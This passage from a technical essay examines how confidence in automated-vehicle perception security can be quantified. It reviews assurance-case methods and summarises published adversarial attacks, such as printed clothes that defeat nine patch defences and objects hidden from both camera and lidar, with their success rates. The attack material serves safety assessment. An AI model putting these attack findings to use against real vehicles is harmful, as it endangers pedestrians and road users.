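Bloomfield and Rushby call this example contrived, because an argument usually divides naturally and a tenth of a test campaign would give less confidence than the whole. Neither point helps with attacks, because engineers can sort stickers by size, colour or position as they please, and the claim that no red sticker works deserves at least as much confidence as the claim that no sticker works. But if confidence about posters is 50 per cent, confidence that the vehicle resists every attack is at most 50 per cent, however many kinds of sticker the engineers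 list.

Gunn and colleagues faced the same difficulty in testing for prime numbers. A prior based on randomly chosen numbers is too optimistic when an adversary can supply a non-prime that is hard to detect. They therefore assumed that the adversary had supplied a non-prime, and calculated how likely it was to go undetected. A manufacturer can similarly ask how likely its vehicle is to withstand an attacker looking for its weakest point.

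### Whether sideclaims and defeaters already cover this

Supporters of Assurance 2.0 could reply that the method already handles dependence through its sideclaim about independence and its search for defeaters. If nobody knows how the items of evidence are related, Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest calculating the result under several assumptions about that relationship. For complex cases, they would rather use a separately justified theory of what a particular combination of evidence can detect than build a Bayesian belief network for the purpose.

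This is a good reply to the objection that the method ignores dependence, because it lets engineers record the dependence and gives them a reason to investigate it. If they find that two teams used the same simulator or the same success criterion, they can change it for one team and so reduce b.

But an assessor can be very confident in a sideclaim and still gain little confidence in the main claim from the evidence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor is 95 per cent confident in the stop-sign claim before seeing any results. Of the remaining 5 per cent, 4 points are for flaws that none of the evidence could reveal and 1 point is for flaws that it could. The assessor is then 96 per cent confident in the sideclaim that the vehicle has no flaw that the evidence could not reveal. But b, the share of the doubt that lies in the blind spot, is 0.8, so even perfect results would raise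 confidence in the stop-sign claim only from 95 to 96 per cent.

Defeaters are limited, as already described, because somebody has to think of them. Engineers can only judge the likelihood of an attack that nobody has imagined, which is the same as estimating b.

Under the standard of indefeasibility, an assessor who considers b = 0.1 plausible should probably stop before calculating anything. The model is still useful for checking a decision to go ahead. Anyone whose confidence rises from 50 per cent to 99 per cent has in effect assumed that b is below about 1 per cent, and a reviewer can ask them to justify that assumption.

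### Estimating b

No test can measure b directly, because the flaws in question are the ones the tests miss. Bloomfield and Littlewood describe assigning values to the parameters of their model as a "huge difficulty", and assigning a value to b is at least as hard.

A manufacturer can, however, estimate b by collecting attacks that appeared after its evidence was complete and that worked on its vehicle, then checking how many of them all four kinds of evidence would have missed. If all four would have missed 6 out of 20 (an invented result), the estimate of b is 30 per cent. With so few attacks, b could plausibly be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent, so the ceiling on confidence from a 50 per cent prior could be anywhere from 65 to 89 per cent. Suppose instead that the evidence would have caught all of 60 such attacks. By the 3/n rule, b could still be as high as 5 per cent, which puts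 the ceiling at about 95 per cent.

These estimates assume that future attacks will resemble published ones. They may also be too high for a vehicle with several flaws, because it fails once the evidence reveals any of them. Experiments in which one attack defeats several defences at once provide a further check.

An assessor who is unsure of b should use its average value to calculate a single confidence figure. A 90 per cent chance that there is no shared blind spot and a 10 per cent chance that one covers every possible flaw give an average of 0.1, so the ceiling is again 90.9 per cent. Confidence is therefore limited even when a shared blind spot probably doesn't exist. If experts disagree about b, a range of confidence figures is more informative. With four passes and a 50 per cent prior, values of b from 0.05 to 0.3 give confidence from 95 down to 77 per cent.

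A manufacturer can also reduce b without knowing its value. Bloomfield and Littlewood discuss choosing arguments whose assumptions are unlikely to fail together, though they expect each argument to then need more evidence. For the stop sign, one argument might rely on the detector and another on the rule about slowing down at mapped junctions, because an unfamiliar sticker would not remove the junction from the map.

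## Attacks that defeat several defences or sensors at once

A vehicle that checks its camera against its lidar can tolerate an error in either one. Manufacturers therefore cite redundancy to argue that fooling one sensor would not endanger anyone. The strength of this argument depends on how often both sensors fail together and whether an attacker can cause that.

### Independent channels and common causes

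A channel is a sensor with enough software to reach the right conclusion on its own. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss an obstacle on 1 approach in 1,000. If they fail independently, both miss it on 1 approach in a million. Testing a single channel to that standard would take millions of approaches, so two ordinary channels seem to support a very demanding claim with far less testing.

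The multiplication is wrong if one event can disable both channels, which engineers call a common-cause failure. Road dirt may cover both sensors, or a mechanic may calibrate both against the same faulty target. A simple model uses a beta factor, β, for the share of a channel's failures that come from such causes. If each channel fails with probability p, then:

P(both fail) ≈ β × p + [(1 − β) × p]²

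With p at 0.001 and β at 0.1, both channels fail on about 1 approach in 10,000, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent. The second term, for separate failures that coincide by chance, contributes less than 1 per cent of the total.

To find common causes of failure, engineers list what the channels share, such as power supply, clock, mounting position, supplier, training data and calibration procedure. They then work out how a problem with each shared item would affect the channels. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicle electronics, requires this kind of analysis. Engineers can respond by separating the power supplies, moving the sensors apart or choosing sensors that work on different physical principles.

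### Programs that fail on the same inputs

Software engineers hoped that programs written by different people would contain different mistakes. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, and Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million inputs. Most versions were very reliable, but they failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, because different people made mistakes on the same hard parts of the problem.

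Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had explained the effect a year earlier. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. For two versions written separately and an input chosen at random:

P(both fail) = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 input in 1,000 is hard, and that each version has a 50 per cent chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each version then fails on 1 input in 2,000. If their failures were independent, both would fail together on 1 input in 4 million, but they actually do so on 1 in 4,000.

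Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model in 1989 to versions developed by different methods. If the inputs that are hard for one version are easy for the other, the two fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. This is a good reason to combine different kinds of sensor. Darkness, for example, impairs a camera but barely affects lidar.

### When somebody causes the failures

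These formulas average over inputs that arrive by chance, but an attacker can choose the input. In the invented example, an attacker who knows which inputs are hard will use one every time, and the same two versions will both fail on 1 attempt in 4 instead of 1 in 4,000. A beta factor estimated from accidental failures has the same limitation, because it doesn't measure how easily someone could produce a common cause on purpose.

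An attacker's job is still harder when the sensors use different physical principles. A sticker changes the colour of an object but not its shape, so it can fool a camera without affecting lidar. As Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) describe in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, using sensor fusion as a defence assumes that nobody can attack all the sources at the same time. If that is true, some fusion method could always rely on a source that still works, but a particular vehicle's software also has to recognise which source that is.

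For the stop-sign claim, the second channel would usually be the stored map, since lidar can't read the sign. Most of the fusion experiments concern obstacles, vehicles and pedestrians, which several sensors can detect.

### One set of clothes and nine defences

Using several defences with a single camera is another form of redundancy. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested how well such defences protect software that detects people. Most of these defences target printed patches, which cover only a small part of the body.

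The team first tested larger patches against a defence that limits unusually strong signals inside the neural network. They measured average precision, a score that rises as the detector finds more people with fewer false alarms. At the usual patch size, the defended detector scored more than 53 per cent against patches designed to get past the defence, while the undefended one scored 37 per cent. When such patches were 1.5 times as wide, the defence no longer made a significant difference. The defended detector still scored over 60 per cent against enlarged patches designed without the defence in mind, so a test with only those patches would not have revealed the problem.

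A person walking behind a very large board would probably attract attention, so Zhang and colleagues printed patterns on shirts and trousers instead. They designed one set of clothes to fool the undefended detector and two defended versions of it. Two people wore the clothes and turned in a circle in front of a camera while the researchers took images at evenly spaced angles. The researchers counted an attack as successful if the detector did not find the person with both a score above 0.5 and a reasonably accurate box.

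The table compares these clothes with a set designed to attack only the undefended detector. Each percentage is the share of images in which the attack succeeded.

| Defence | Used in designing the combined clothes? | Clothes for the undefended detector | Combined clothes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Training on manipulated images | Yes | 5.47% | 64.84% |
| Limiting strong internal signals (FNC) | Yes | 95.31% | 98.44% |
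| Smoothing abrupt changes in the image (LGS) | No | 28.12% | 82.81% |
| Masking unusually detailed areas (IDBD) | No | 25.00% | 69.53% |
| Finding and removing patches (SAC) | No | 96.09% | 96.09% |
| Limiting signals in suspicious areas (APE) | No | 92.19% | 94.53% |
| Adding a protective frame to the image (UDF) | No | 72.66% | 81.25% |
| Finding and repainting irregular areas (Jedi) | No | 78.91% | 87.50% |
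| Detecting patches (NAPGuard) | No | 96.09% | 96.09% |

(The abstract gives 96.06 per cent for the undefended detector.)

Training on manipulated images would have looked like an excellent defence if tested only with the first set of clothes, which succeeded in 5.47 per cent of attacks. The combined clothes raised that to 64.84 per cent, which was still their lowest success rate against any of the nine defences. They also did much better than the first set against smoothing and masking, two defences that had not been used in designing them, so an attacker may not need to know every defence in advance.

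The defeat of all nine defences would be stronger evidence of a common weakness if each had provided some protection. SAC and NAPGuard appear to have provided none, because their results were exactly the same as the undefended detector's for all four sets of clothes in the study. The published rates also don't show what share of images defeated all nine defences, which could be anything from zero to 64.84 per cent. This uncertainty matters less for a claim about the worst attack, because the same clothes defeated each defence far more often than 1 time in 100.

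The clothes worked less well from the side, where the camera saw less of the pattern. From the front, they succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time against every defence. Greater distance reduced the success rate for most defences, but it stayed above 20 per cent at every distance tested.

This was still a small experiment. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/128, which suggests 128 images for each set of clothes, and many of them show the same person moments apart. The physical test used the same research detector for all nine defences. A vehicle might also use lidar or earlier images, and it might brake for something it could not identify as a person.

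### Better results against printed patches

Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) report more favourable results in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*. They compared 11 defences using 94 kinds of patch, 11 detectors and 94,000 images. Without a defence, the detectors had an average precision of 31 per cent for people in attacked images. The three best defences raised this to about 76 per cent.

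The team then printed 30 kinds of patch and took 540 photographs of them from different distances and angles and in different light. Defences that had done well on digital images generally did well on the photographs too. The exception was PAD, which had been among the best. It found the patches but also mistook people for patches and removed them from the image.

Among the defences that look for patches, PAD also withstood adaptive attacks best, while attackers easily got past SAC. However, PAD takes about half a minute per image, far too slow for a moving vehicle. A manufacturer that chose PAD for its resistance to adaptive attacks would have missed two problems that appear in a different test.

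In the benchmark, NAPGuard raised the average precision of Faster R-CNN from 46 to 86 per cent, but it made no difference when Zhang and colleagues used the same detector against their adversarial clothes. The two studies used different settings and measures, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, testing NAPGuard only with patches like those in the benchmark would have given good evidence of resistance to patches and almost none about clothes.

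The benchmark also shows that broader training data can help defences handle kinds of attack they were not trained on, though the gain varies widely between defences. Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on their larger collection, and all three did better against two kinds of patch left out of the retraining. SAC improved the most, from 4 to 71 per cent average precision on one kind, while another defence rose only from 18 to 22 per cent on the same kind.

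### How often researchers test fusion

Khan and colleagues reviewed 48 studies, only seven of which attack sensor fusion. Three of these manipulate a single sensor and four manipulate more than one. Two of the seven concern the vehicle's estimate of its own position, not the objects around it.

Fusion is much more popular as a remedy. Khan and colleagues list 16 studies in a table as proposing it as a defence, although their text says the same 16 introduce defences against threats to fusion. They add that these papers offer no evidence that the proposed fusion would stop the attack in question. Only 15 of the 48 studies include real-world tests, and even fewer cover a range of weather and lighting.

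The small number of published attacks on sensor fusion is poor evidence that fusion resists attack. Khan and colleagues say there are few partly because researchers need expensive equipment to coordinate attacks on several sensors and rarely have access to the fusion software in commercial vehicles. If a manufacturer finds no published attack on its combination of sensors, the reason may be that nobody has tried to attack that combination.

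### Physical attacks on fused sensors

Cao and colleagues used full knowledge of the fusion software to design a printed object that would escape detection by both camera and lidar. With a lidar mounted on a real vehicle, the object went undetected in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature set-up with both sensors, neither detected it at 85 to 90 per cent of 20 randomly chosen positions. In simulation, a complete driving system hit a cone designed this way in all 100 runs and never hit an ordinary cone.

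Cao and colleagues also tried these objects on fusion methods other than the one the objects were designed to attack, and the attacks still succeeded about 75 per cent of the time on average. Changing the fusion software would therefore not remove the common cause.

Adding radar doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving* (Zhu, Miao and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on camera, lidar and radar together on a real test vehicle. Two small objects continuously hid another vehicle from the test vehicle's perception system.

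An attacker may not need to deceive every sensor. The survey *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes a 2022 attack that sent false signals only to the lidar. The attack compromised all eight perception algorithms in the study, including some that combined lidar with a camera.

### Newer results from 2026

Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, help explain how an attack on one sensor can defeat a combination of sensors. They disturbed either the camera images or the radar measurements in recorded driving data, never both. Strong blurring of the images lowered one object detector's score from 0.473 to 0.353, while deleting 70 per cent of the radar points lowered it only from 0.575 to 0.559. The starting scores differ between the two experiments, so only the falls are comparable. In one distance-estimation system, strong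 blurring made the average error about five times as large.

Zhou and colleagues attribute the small effect of the radar attacks largely to how little the models depend on radar, so the result is not good evidence of robustness. Object detectors of this kind often use the camera to propose objects and then keep only the radar measurements that match a proposal. If the camera proposes nothing, a radar reflection from a real obstacle may be discarded. The two sensors then act as a single channel, so their failure probabilities cannot be multiplied.

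Complete driving programs can have the same weakness. *AD²* (Sahu, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) disturbed only the camera images of two programs that combine several sensors. The driving score, which rewards progress along the route and penalises collisions and traffic offences, fell by up to 99 per cent. The test used one simulated route of 1,130 metres.

More cameras may add little protection if one pattern can fool them all. Lyu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception*, covered a full-size car with a printed pattern and photographed it with six cameras arranged as on an automated vehicle. Three models not used to design the pattern missed the car in 51 per cent of the cases where they had detected it in normal paint. In simulation, further training on images of the pattern restored much of the lost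 performance, and almost all of it for one model. That test used the same pattern, so it doesn't show how well the retrained models would resist a new one.

Khan and Hasan (2026), in *Cross-Modal Phantom*, tried to create false objects instead of hiding real ones. They added matching false data to recorded camera images and lidar scans, and the detector reported the non-existent object in 342 of 400 scenes, or 85.5 per cent. This rate assumes that an attacker can produce convincing signals in both sensors, which the experiment did not test. The detector was based on PointPillars, a model for lidar data, so a comparison using false lidar data alone would be needed to tell whether the matching image made any difference.

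### What the results imply for b

When all the evidence covers one family of attacks, these experiments make it hard to defend a near-zero value for b, the chance that a flaw lies in a shared blind spot. Tests with small patches can miss attacks that use clothing, and a redundancy analysis that assumes only one sensor is deceived will miss an object that deceives two.

But none of the success rates is an estimate of b. The 64.84 per cent in Zhang and colleagues' experiment is the share of images in which one attack worked, not a share of possible flaws. Researchers also look for attacks that work and publish those, so the published record doesn't show how many attempts failed.

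The rates also depend on the system and the scene. Most of the published attacks on traffic signs failed on the production cars described earlier. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang (2026) rebuilt real places as computer models to examine the same patch from many viewpoints. Patches that worked from the view they were designed for often failed outside a narrow range of distances and angles. The usual method of pasting a patch onto a flat image sometimes predicted a high success rate for close, slanting views where the real patch almost never worked.

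Two manufacturers with identical vehicles can have different values of b. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor divides the possible flaws into three groups: 50 per cent involve small patches, 30 per cent involve clothes or other large printed surfaces, and 20 per cent involve something nobody has considered. The first manufacturer tests only small patches, so b is 0.5. The second also tests large surfaces, so b is 0.2. If confidence in each vehicle starts at 50 per cent and the tests find every flaw within their scope, clean results raise it to 67 per cent for the first manufacturer and 83 per cent for the second.

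Testing each sensor or defence separately would be less effective against attacks that target several at once. The manufacturer also has to let a team study the finished vehicle and design attacks against all its sensors and defences together. If the manufacturer then changes a defence, the team has to design a new attack, because the old one was designed for the previous defences.

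## Whether the methods have been shown to work

A manufacturer may have a reasonable estimate of b and a good reason for its formula, and still get the wrong confidence figure. Finding out how often this happens would require comparing many such figures with what attackers later achieved, and no such comparison appears to have been published for vehicle perception. The available evidence consists of counterexamples, a few small studies of assessors, and interviews with people who work on assurance cases.

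### Counterexamples from NASA

Graydon and Holloway's review for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016), covered twelve methods. Five used Bayesian belief networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something closely related, and one used weighted averages. Most of the original papers supported their method with a single example that gave a plausible result. Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each example and then changed the evidence to see whether the result still made sense. They kept the original weights and rules where they could, so that nobody could dismiss a counterexample as a misuse of the method. They found counterexamples for nine of the twelve methods. For two of the other three, the papers contained no example Graydon and Holloway could reproduce.

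Six of the twelve methods let good evidence hide missing or contrary evidence. One of them, by Ayoub, Chang, Sokolsky and Lee, scores the evidence about each hazard and averages the scores. In one counterexample, a system has 21 hazards. For 20 of them, a mathematical proof shows that the engineers have eliminated the hazard, and each proof scores 0.8 for sufficiency. The evidence about the last hazard scores 0.815, so the whole system scores 0.801. If somebody typed the wrong premises into the proof software for hazard 20, that proof is worthless and its score drops to 0.05. The system's score drops only to 0.765, and the method still accepts the system. The method also accepts the system, with a score of 0.777, if operating records show that hazard 21 occurs far more often than the safety limit allows.

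The score also depends on how engineers divide the argument, as in the earlier example of one subclaim split into ten. If they merge the nineteen well-supported hazards into one, without changing the system or the evidence, the average covers three scores instead of 21 and falls from 0.765 to 0.555. Graydon and Holloway report 0.079 and conclude that the system would now be rejected, but they divided the sum of the three scores by 21 instead of 3. The correct drop, to 0.555, might not change the decision.

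Another counterexample uses a network by Zhao, Zhang, Lu and Zeng. The argument is that a system is safe because its engineers have eliminated hazards A and B, which is convincing only if there are no other hazards. With 99.9 per cent confidence that the hazard list is complete, the network gives 90.0 per cent confidence in safety. Graydon and Holloway then cut confidence in the list to 0.1 per cent, and confidence in safety fell only to 86.4 per cent. The published results fit this formula, where c is the confidence that the list is complete:

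confidence in safety = 0.9 × [1 − 0.04 × (1 − c)]

A manufacturer using such a network could therefore learn that its list of attacks was certainly incomplete and see the calculated confidence fall by only 4 per cent. This small drop comes from a probability table that its creators called "very arbitrary".

A third example is the SERENE project's network, which represents the frequency and severity of failures separately. Graydon and Holloway describe two systems with the same four failure frequencies and the same four severities. In one system the worst failure is among the rarest, and in the other it is the most common. The expected harm is nearly a million times as great in the second system, but the network gives the same result for both. An adaptive attacker deliberately links frequency to severity by repeating whichever attack does the most damage.

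### Bloomfield and Rushby's replies

Bloomfield and Rushby admit that their formulas would also give a high figure for nineteen strong subclaims and one weak one. With invented confidences of 95 per cent for the nineteen and 5 per cent for the other, the plain average is 90.5 per cent. They reply that nobody would calculate this average in Assurance 2.0, because assessors first have to judge the argument sound and would never accept a subclaim at 5 per cent as true. Engineers would also have to deal with contrary evidence, such as the operating records, as a defeater before the calculation.

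This is a good answer to the example as written, because the analyst in it already knows that the proof is worthless. It works less well if the weak subclaim warrants 60 per cent confidence. A reviewer might accept that subclaim as true, and the average would then be 93 per cent, even though the probability that all twenty subclaims are true is at most 60 per cent. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the numerical stage helps people find subclaims that are true but weakly supported, and it can if somebody looks at the individual figures as well as the combined one.

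The reply fails if nobody notices the mistake in the proof software. The subclaim then passes the logical check and also receives a high confidence. How much this inflates confidence depends on the reviewers. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one in five submitted arguments contains a false premise, and reviewers catch 80 per cent of these without rejecting any sound argument. About 4.8 per cent of the arguments they accept are then unsound. If an unsound argument provides no support, a calculated confidence of 99.5 per cent should be reduced to 94.8 per cent, or to 88.4 per cent if reviewers catch only half of the unsound arguments.

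Nobody knows the real detection rate, but BlackBerry QNX's engineers found more than twenty problems that the company's earlier assurance cases had missed, even though auditors had approved all of those cases. Reviewers can also share the testers' blind spot, so an assessor should include the soundness review when estimating b.

The reply about the hazard list depends much less on the soundness review. Assurance 2.0 treats the completeness of the list as a sideclaim and multiplies by the confidence in it:

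| Confidence that the list is complete | Network's confidence in safety | Assurance 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 90.0% | 89.9% |
| 85% | 89.5% | 76.5% |
| 0.1% | 86.4% | 0.09% |

Bloomfield and Rushby misquote the lowest value as 0.01 per cent, so their report gives 0.009 per cent in the last cell. They add that reviewers would reject the last case as unsound anyway, but the multiplication gives a clear warning even if reviewers don't reject it. The multiplication only works if somebody has written down the sideclaim and honestly estimated their confidence in it. For the stop-sign claim, an assessor who is 60 per cent sure that the list of printed alterations is complete could not report more than 60 per cent confidence overall.

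Bloomfield and Rushby do not respond to the SERENE example. They consider the method too different from their own because it builds its network directly instead of starting from an assurance argument.

### Tests on assessors

Only two of the twelve methods came with any evidence from people other than their creators. Łukasz Cyra and Janusz Górski gave simple arguments to 31 master's students, who judged how strongly the premises supported the conclusion. When a student judged the same argument twice, the two answers typically differed by 0.62 to 1.03 steps on the rating scale, depending on the type of argument. The method's answers differed from the students' by 0.66 to 1.10 steps.

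The method therefore predicted the students' judgments about as well as the students repeated their own judgments. But Cyra and Górski had also used the experiment to set the method's parameters, and Graydon and Holloway found no sign of a test on separate data. The experiment used the students' opinions as the standard of accuracy. If most students overlooked the same flaw in an argument, a method that failed to account for the flaw would still have scored well.

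The other evidence was a survey of 21 safety experts who had watched a presentation about a method by Nair, Walkinshaw, Kelly and de la Vara. Thirteen agreed that the method would lead to more accurate assessments, and eight neither agreed nor disagreed. Graydon and Holloway point out that people in surveys sometimes give the answer they think the researchers want. The experts also could only guess, because they had no data on the method's accuracy.

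Graydon and Holloway's test of this method shows that an assessor can follow the instructions and still reach an absurd result. The assessor must answer whether different people wrote and checked the hazard log, whether records show who attended the workshops, and whether there is information about the staff's competence. Two engineers with a long record of incompetence could earn the top score on every question, because that record would count as information about their competence.

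*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026) measured agreement between two assessors who scored 30 instances of security controls for AI software from 0 to 3. They gave the same score in 60 per cent of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7 per cent. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.58 or 0.73, depending on how heavily it penalised larger disagreements. The assessors disagreed mostly when documents described a control but nothing showed that anyone enforced it. Assessors of a vehicle fleet could have the same difficulty if they found a written plan to investigate missed signs but no record of an investigation.

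This study is small, with two assessors and 30 scores, and it doesn't show whether either assessor was right. It also isn't about perception. No controlled experiment seems to have measured how well assessors agree, or how often they are right, about whether a vehicle's perception resists attack.

### What practitioners do instead

For *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2025), Simon Diemert, Caleb Shortt and Jens Weber interviewed 19 people who had worked on real assurance cases. The interviewees' most common methods were peer review, searching for defeaters and comparing the case with a checklist. Most preferred such qualitative methods to quantitative ones. Their reasons included the extra work, poor guidance, subjective inputs and results that were hard to interpret. Some doubted that quantitative methods were trustworthy or, as Bloomfield and Rushby report, that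 a nuanced assessment could be "reduced to a number".

Nineteen interviews can show why people avoid a method, but not how common each reason is across the industry. They also don't show that peer review is more accurate than a calculation. Graydon and Holloway still see a reason to prefer words when neither approach has been validated, because readers may trust a number more than they should.

The concern about effort is easier to investigate. Diemert and Weber estimated the effort three methods require. They found that Certus, the method that uses phrases such as "very high" belief, could require the most decisions in the worst case but took less effort on average than Bayesian belief networks or Dempster-Shafer theory. Diemert also examined how Certus combines beliefs, how sensitive it is to changes and what kinds of reasoning it can express, and applied it in one case study. These checks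 help find design faults, but they don't show that claims with "very high" belief are true more often than claims with "high" belief.

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* reports a trial on part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyber attacks. High confidence was hard to reach, and according to the paper, it would probably be harder still for a whole case. However, the trial used independent claims that all had to be true, and the paper suggests that several different arguments for one claim might give higher confidence.

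### Three values instead of a probability

Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, avoid confidence figures altogether. They label each claim true, false or uncertain, and use "true" or "false" only if the knowledge behind the label is strong. To count as strong, it has to meet four criteria:

- The evidence points in one direction, there is enough of it, and somebody has actively looked for counterevidence.
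- Its interpretation is uncontroversial, and somebody has looked for hidden assumptions and biases.
- It comes from a trusted source without a conflict of interest, or such a source has verified it.
- The people who produced it used recognised methods correctly, or independent experts have approved any new methods.

Even when the knowledge supporting a claim is weak, engineers can treat the claim as an assumption if they can enforce it or would notice and respond if it became false. They can also make the claim a condition that someone else must guarantee.

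In this system, a parent claim takes the value its subclaims give it only if its sideclaim is true. If the sideclaim is false or uncertain, the parent claim is uncertain, even if every subclaim is true. The claim of safety would therefore be uncertain when the hazard list is almost certainly incomplete. A claim that needs all twenty of its subclaims is true only if they all are, so nineteen strong subclaims could not make up for a weak one.

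Hafver and colleagues demonstrate this with software that looks for cracks in photographs. The top claim is that the software finds cracks as well as an expert who inspects the structure in person. In tests, it did as well as experts looking at the same photographs. But nobody had ruled out that experts might find more cracks in person than in photographs, so the top claim was uncertain. Many perception tests have a similar gap because they measure a detector's performance on pictures of altered signs, not the vehicle's behaviour at a junction.

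They also show how to turn their rule into a probability, though they advise against it. If A is the confidence in the combined subclaims and B the confidence in the sideclaim, the confidence in the parent claim is:

A × B + 0.5 × (1 − B)

When confidence is 0.1 per cent in the hazard list and 90 per cent in the subclaims, Hafver and colleagues' calculation gives 50 per cent confidence in the parent claim, while Assurance 2.0 gives 0.09 per cent. The results differ because, if the sideclaim fails, Hafver and colleagues treat the parent claim as unknown, while Assurance 2.0 gives it no credit. The 0.09 per cent is therefore better understood as the support that the argument provides than as the probability that the system is safe.

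The three values do not solve the problem of shared blind spots, because evidence can meet all four criteria and still miss an unfamiliar attack. Assessors who took that possibility seriously would label most broad claims about resistance to attack as uncertain. That would be honest, but it would not help a manufacturer choose between two designs whose resistance is uncertain. Hafver and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real cases.

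### A compositional semantics

*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* still expresses confidence as numbers but reports belief, disbelief and uncertainty separately. "Compositional" means that fixed rules determine confidence in the whole argument from confidence in its parts. Engineers classify each step by its purpose. They use the subjective logic version of "and" if all the subclaims have to be true, "or" if any one is enough, and fusion, which combines the values from each source, if several sources support the same claim.

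Every link in the argument also needs two opinions on how likely the conclusion is, one if the premise is true and one if it is false. This makes a doubtful inference visible even when the evidence is excellent. In the paper's example, three items of evidence have beliefs of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and the top claim gets a belief of 0.74, a disbelief of 0.05 and an uncertainty of 0.21. Even with complete belief in all three items, belief in the top claim reaches only 0.86, because each link adds some uncertainty.

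A manufacturer could use this method to see whether low confidence came from bad results or from missing evidence. But the operators for "and", "or" and cumulative fusion all assume independent evidence. According to the paper, that assumption is often false, such as when several measurements use the same dataset. The paper gives an example of the calculation but does not compare the results with what happened to real systems.

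### What a validation would need

Graydon and Holloway propose three tests for any method. Different assessors should get similar results from the same argument. Different but acceptable arguments about the same system should also give similar results. Systems rated with higher confidence should have fewer accidents. The first test is necessary but not enough, because a method that always gave "medium" as its result would pass it.

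For perception security, the third test needs successful attacks as outcomes instead of accidents. A study could work like this:

1. Several manufacturers state precise claims, each with a threat model, a software release and an end date.
2. Separate teams assess the same evidence with different methods and record their confidence before any new attacks take place. Another team gives its judgment without a formal method, as a comparison.
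3. Independent attackers spend a fixed amount of time and money on each vehicle, and also try relevant attacks that researchers publish during the period.
4. The organisers score each confidence figure against the result.

Calibration means that about 90 per cent of the claims given 90 per cent confidence turn out to be true. The Brier score combines calibration with the ability to tell true claims from false ones. It is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated confidence and o is 1 if the claim was true and 0 if it was false, so lower scores are better. In this invented example, attackers disprove 5 of 20 claims:

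| Confidence that the assessor reported | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 95% for every claim | 0.228 |
| 75% for every claim | 0.188 |
| 90% for the 15 that survived, 30% for the 5 that failed | 0.030 |

The second assessor is perfectly calibrated but can't tell a good vehicle from a bad one. The third is slightly too cautious about the good vehicles but much more useful. The Brier score hardly distinguishes between 95 and 99.9 per cent confidence in a claim that turns out to be false, so a study of very high confidence should also use a logarithmic score. With natural logarithms, the penalty for a false claim rises from 3.0 at 95 per cent confidence to 6.9 at 99.9 per cent.

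Testing such high figures would take many claims. By the 3/n rule, about 300 independent claims would all have to survive to show, at 95 per cent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100 fail. Twenty vehicles with the same perception software don't provide twenty independent results, because a single new attack might defeat them all. The study would need vehicles with different designs and enough time for several new kinds of attack to appear.

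The attackers may also fail to disprove a false claim. If 20 per cent of the claims are false and the attackers disprove 70 per cent of those (again invented numbers), 86 per cent of the claims will survive. A method that reported 86 per cent confidence for every claim would then look perfectly calibrated, although only 80 per cent of the claims were true. Several attack teams with different backgrounds would reduce this error but not eliminate it.

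A manufacturer could start with Graydon and Holloway's first test, which needs no attackers. Ten assessors could separately apply the same method to the same existing evidence about the stop-sign claim. If their confidence figures ranged from 60 to 95 per cent, the manufacturer would know that its reported confidence depended heavily on which assessor it chose.

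## One perception claim worked through each method

The choice of method can change a confidence figure as much as the choice of assessor. In the following example, four favourable results support one claim, and confidence in it ranges from 77 to 99 per cent depending on how the assessor combines the results. All the probabilities are invented.

### The claim and the evidence

> The attacker owns and has studied a vehicle of the same model, and can wear or carry printed material. They cannot find a pattern that, on more than 1 in 100 approaches, makes the perception system miss an adult pedestrian or report the pedestrian too late for the vehicle to stop. The claim covers the current software release during its first twelve months on sale, in daylight on dry urban roads at up to 40 km/h.

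The assessor starts 50 per cent confident in the claim. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that a vehicle always passes if the claim is true of it. The last column shows how confident the assessor would be after seeing that item alone.

| Evidence | Favourable result | Chance of this result if the claim is false | Confidence from this item alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Testers find no pattern that breaks the limit | 0.4 | 71.4% |
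| Test suite | The detector finds the pedestrians in a fixed set of altered images | 0.3 | 76.9% |
| Redundancy analysis | Lidar and radar would reveal a pedestrian whom the camera misses | 0.5 | 66.7% |
| Monitoring | Six months of records from a trial fleet show no successful attack | 0.8 | 55.6% |

Monitoring has the least weight because a vulnerable fleet that nobody attacks also has clean records. People tend to give service history more weight than this. Diemert and colleagues cite the British Nimrod aircraft that crashed in Afghanistan in 2006. Investigators found that everyone involved had assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after thirty years of successful flying, so its safety case had become a paperwork exercise.

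### Ten doubts

Eliminative argumentation uses a list of doubts instead of these probabilities. Goodenough and colleagues start a doubt about the evidence with "But" and a doubt about the claim or the inference with "Unless", which makes it easier to see what each doubt is about.

| | Evidence | Doubt | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
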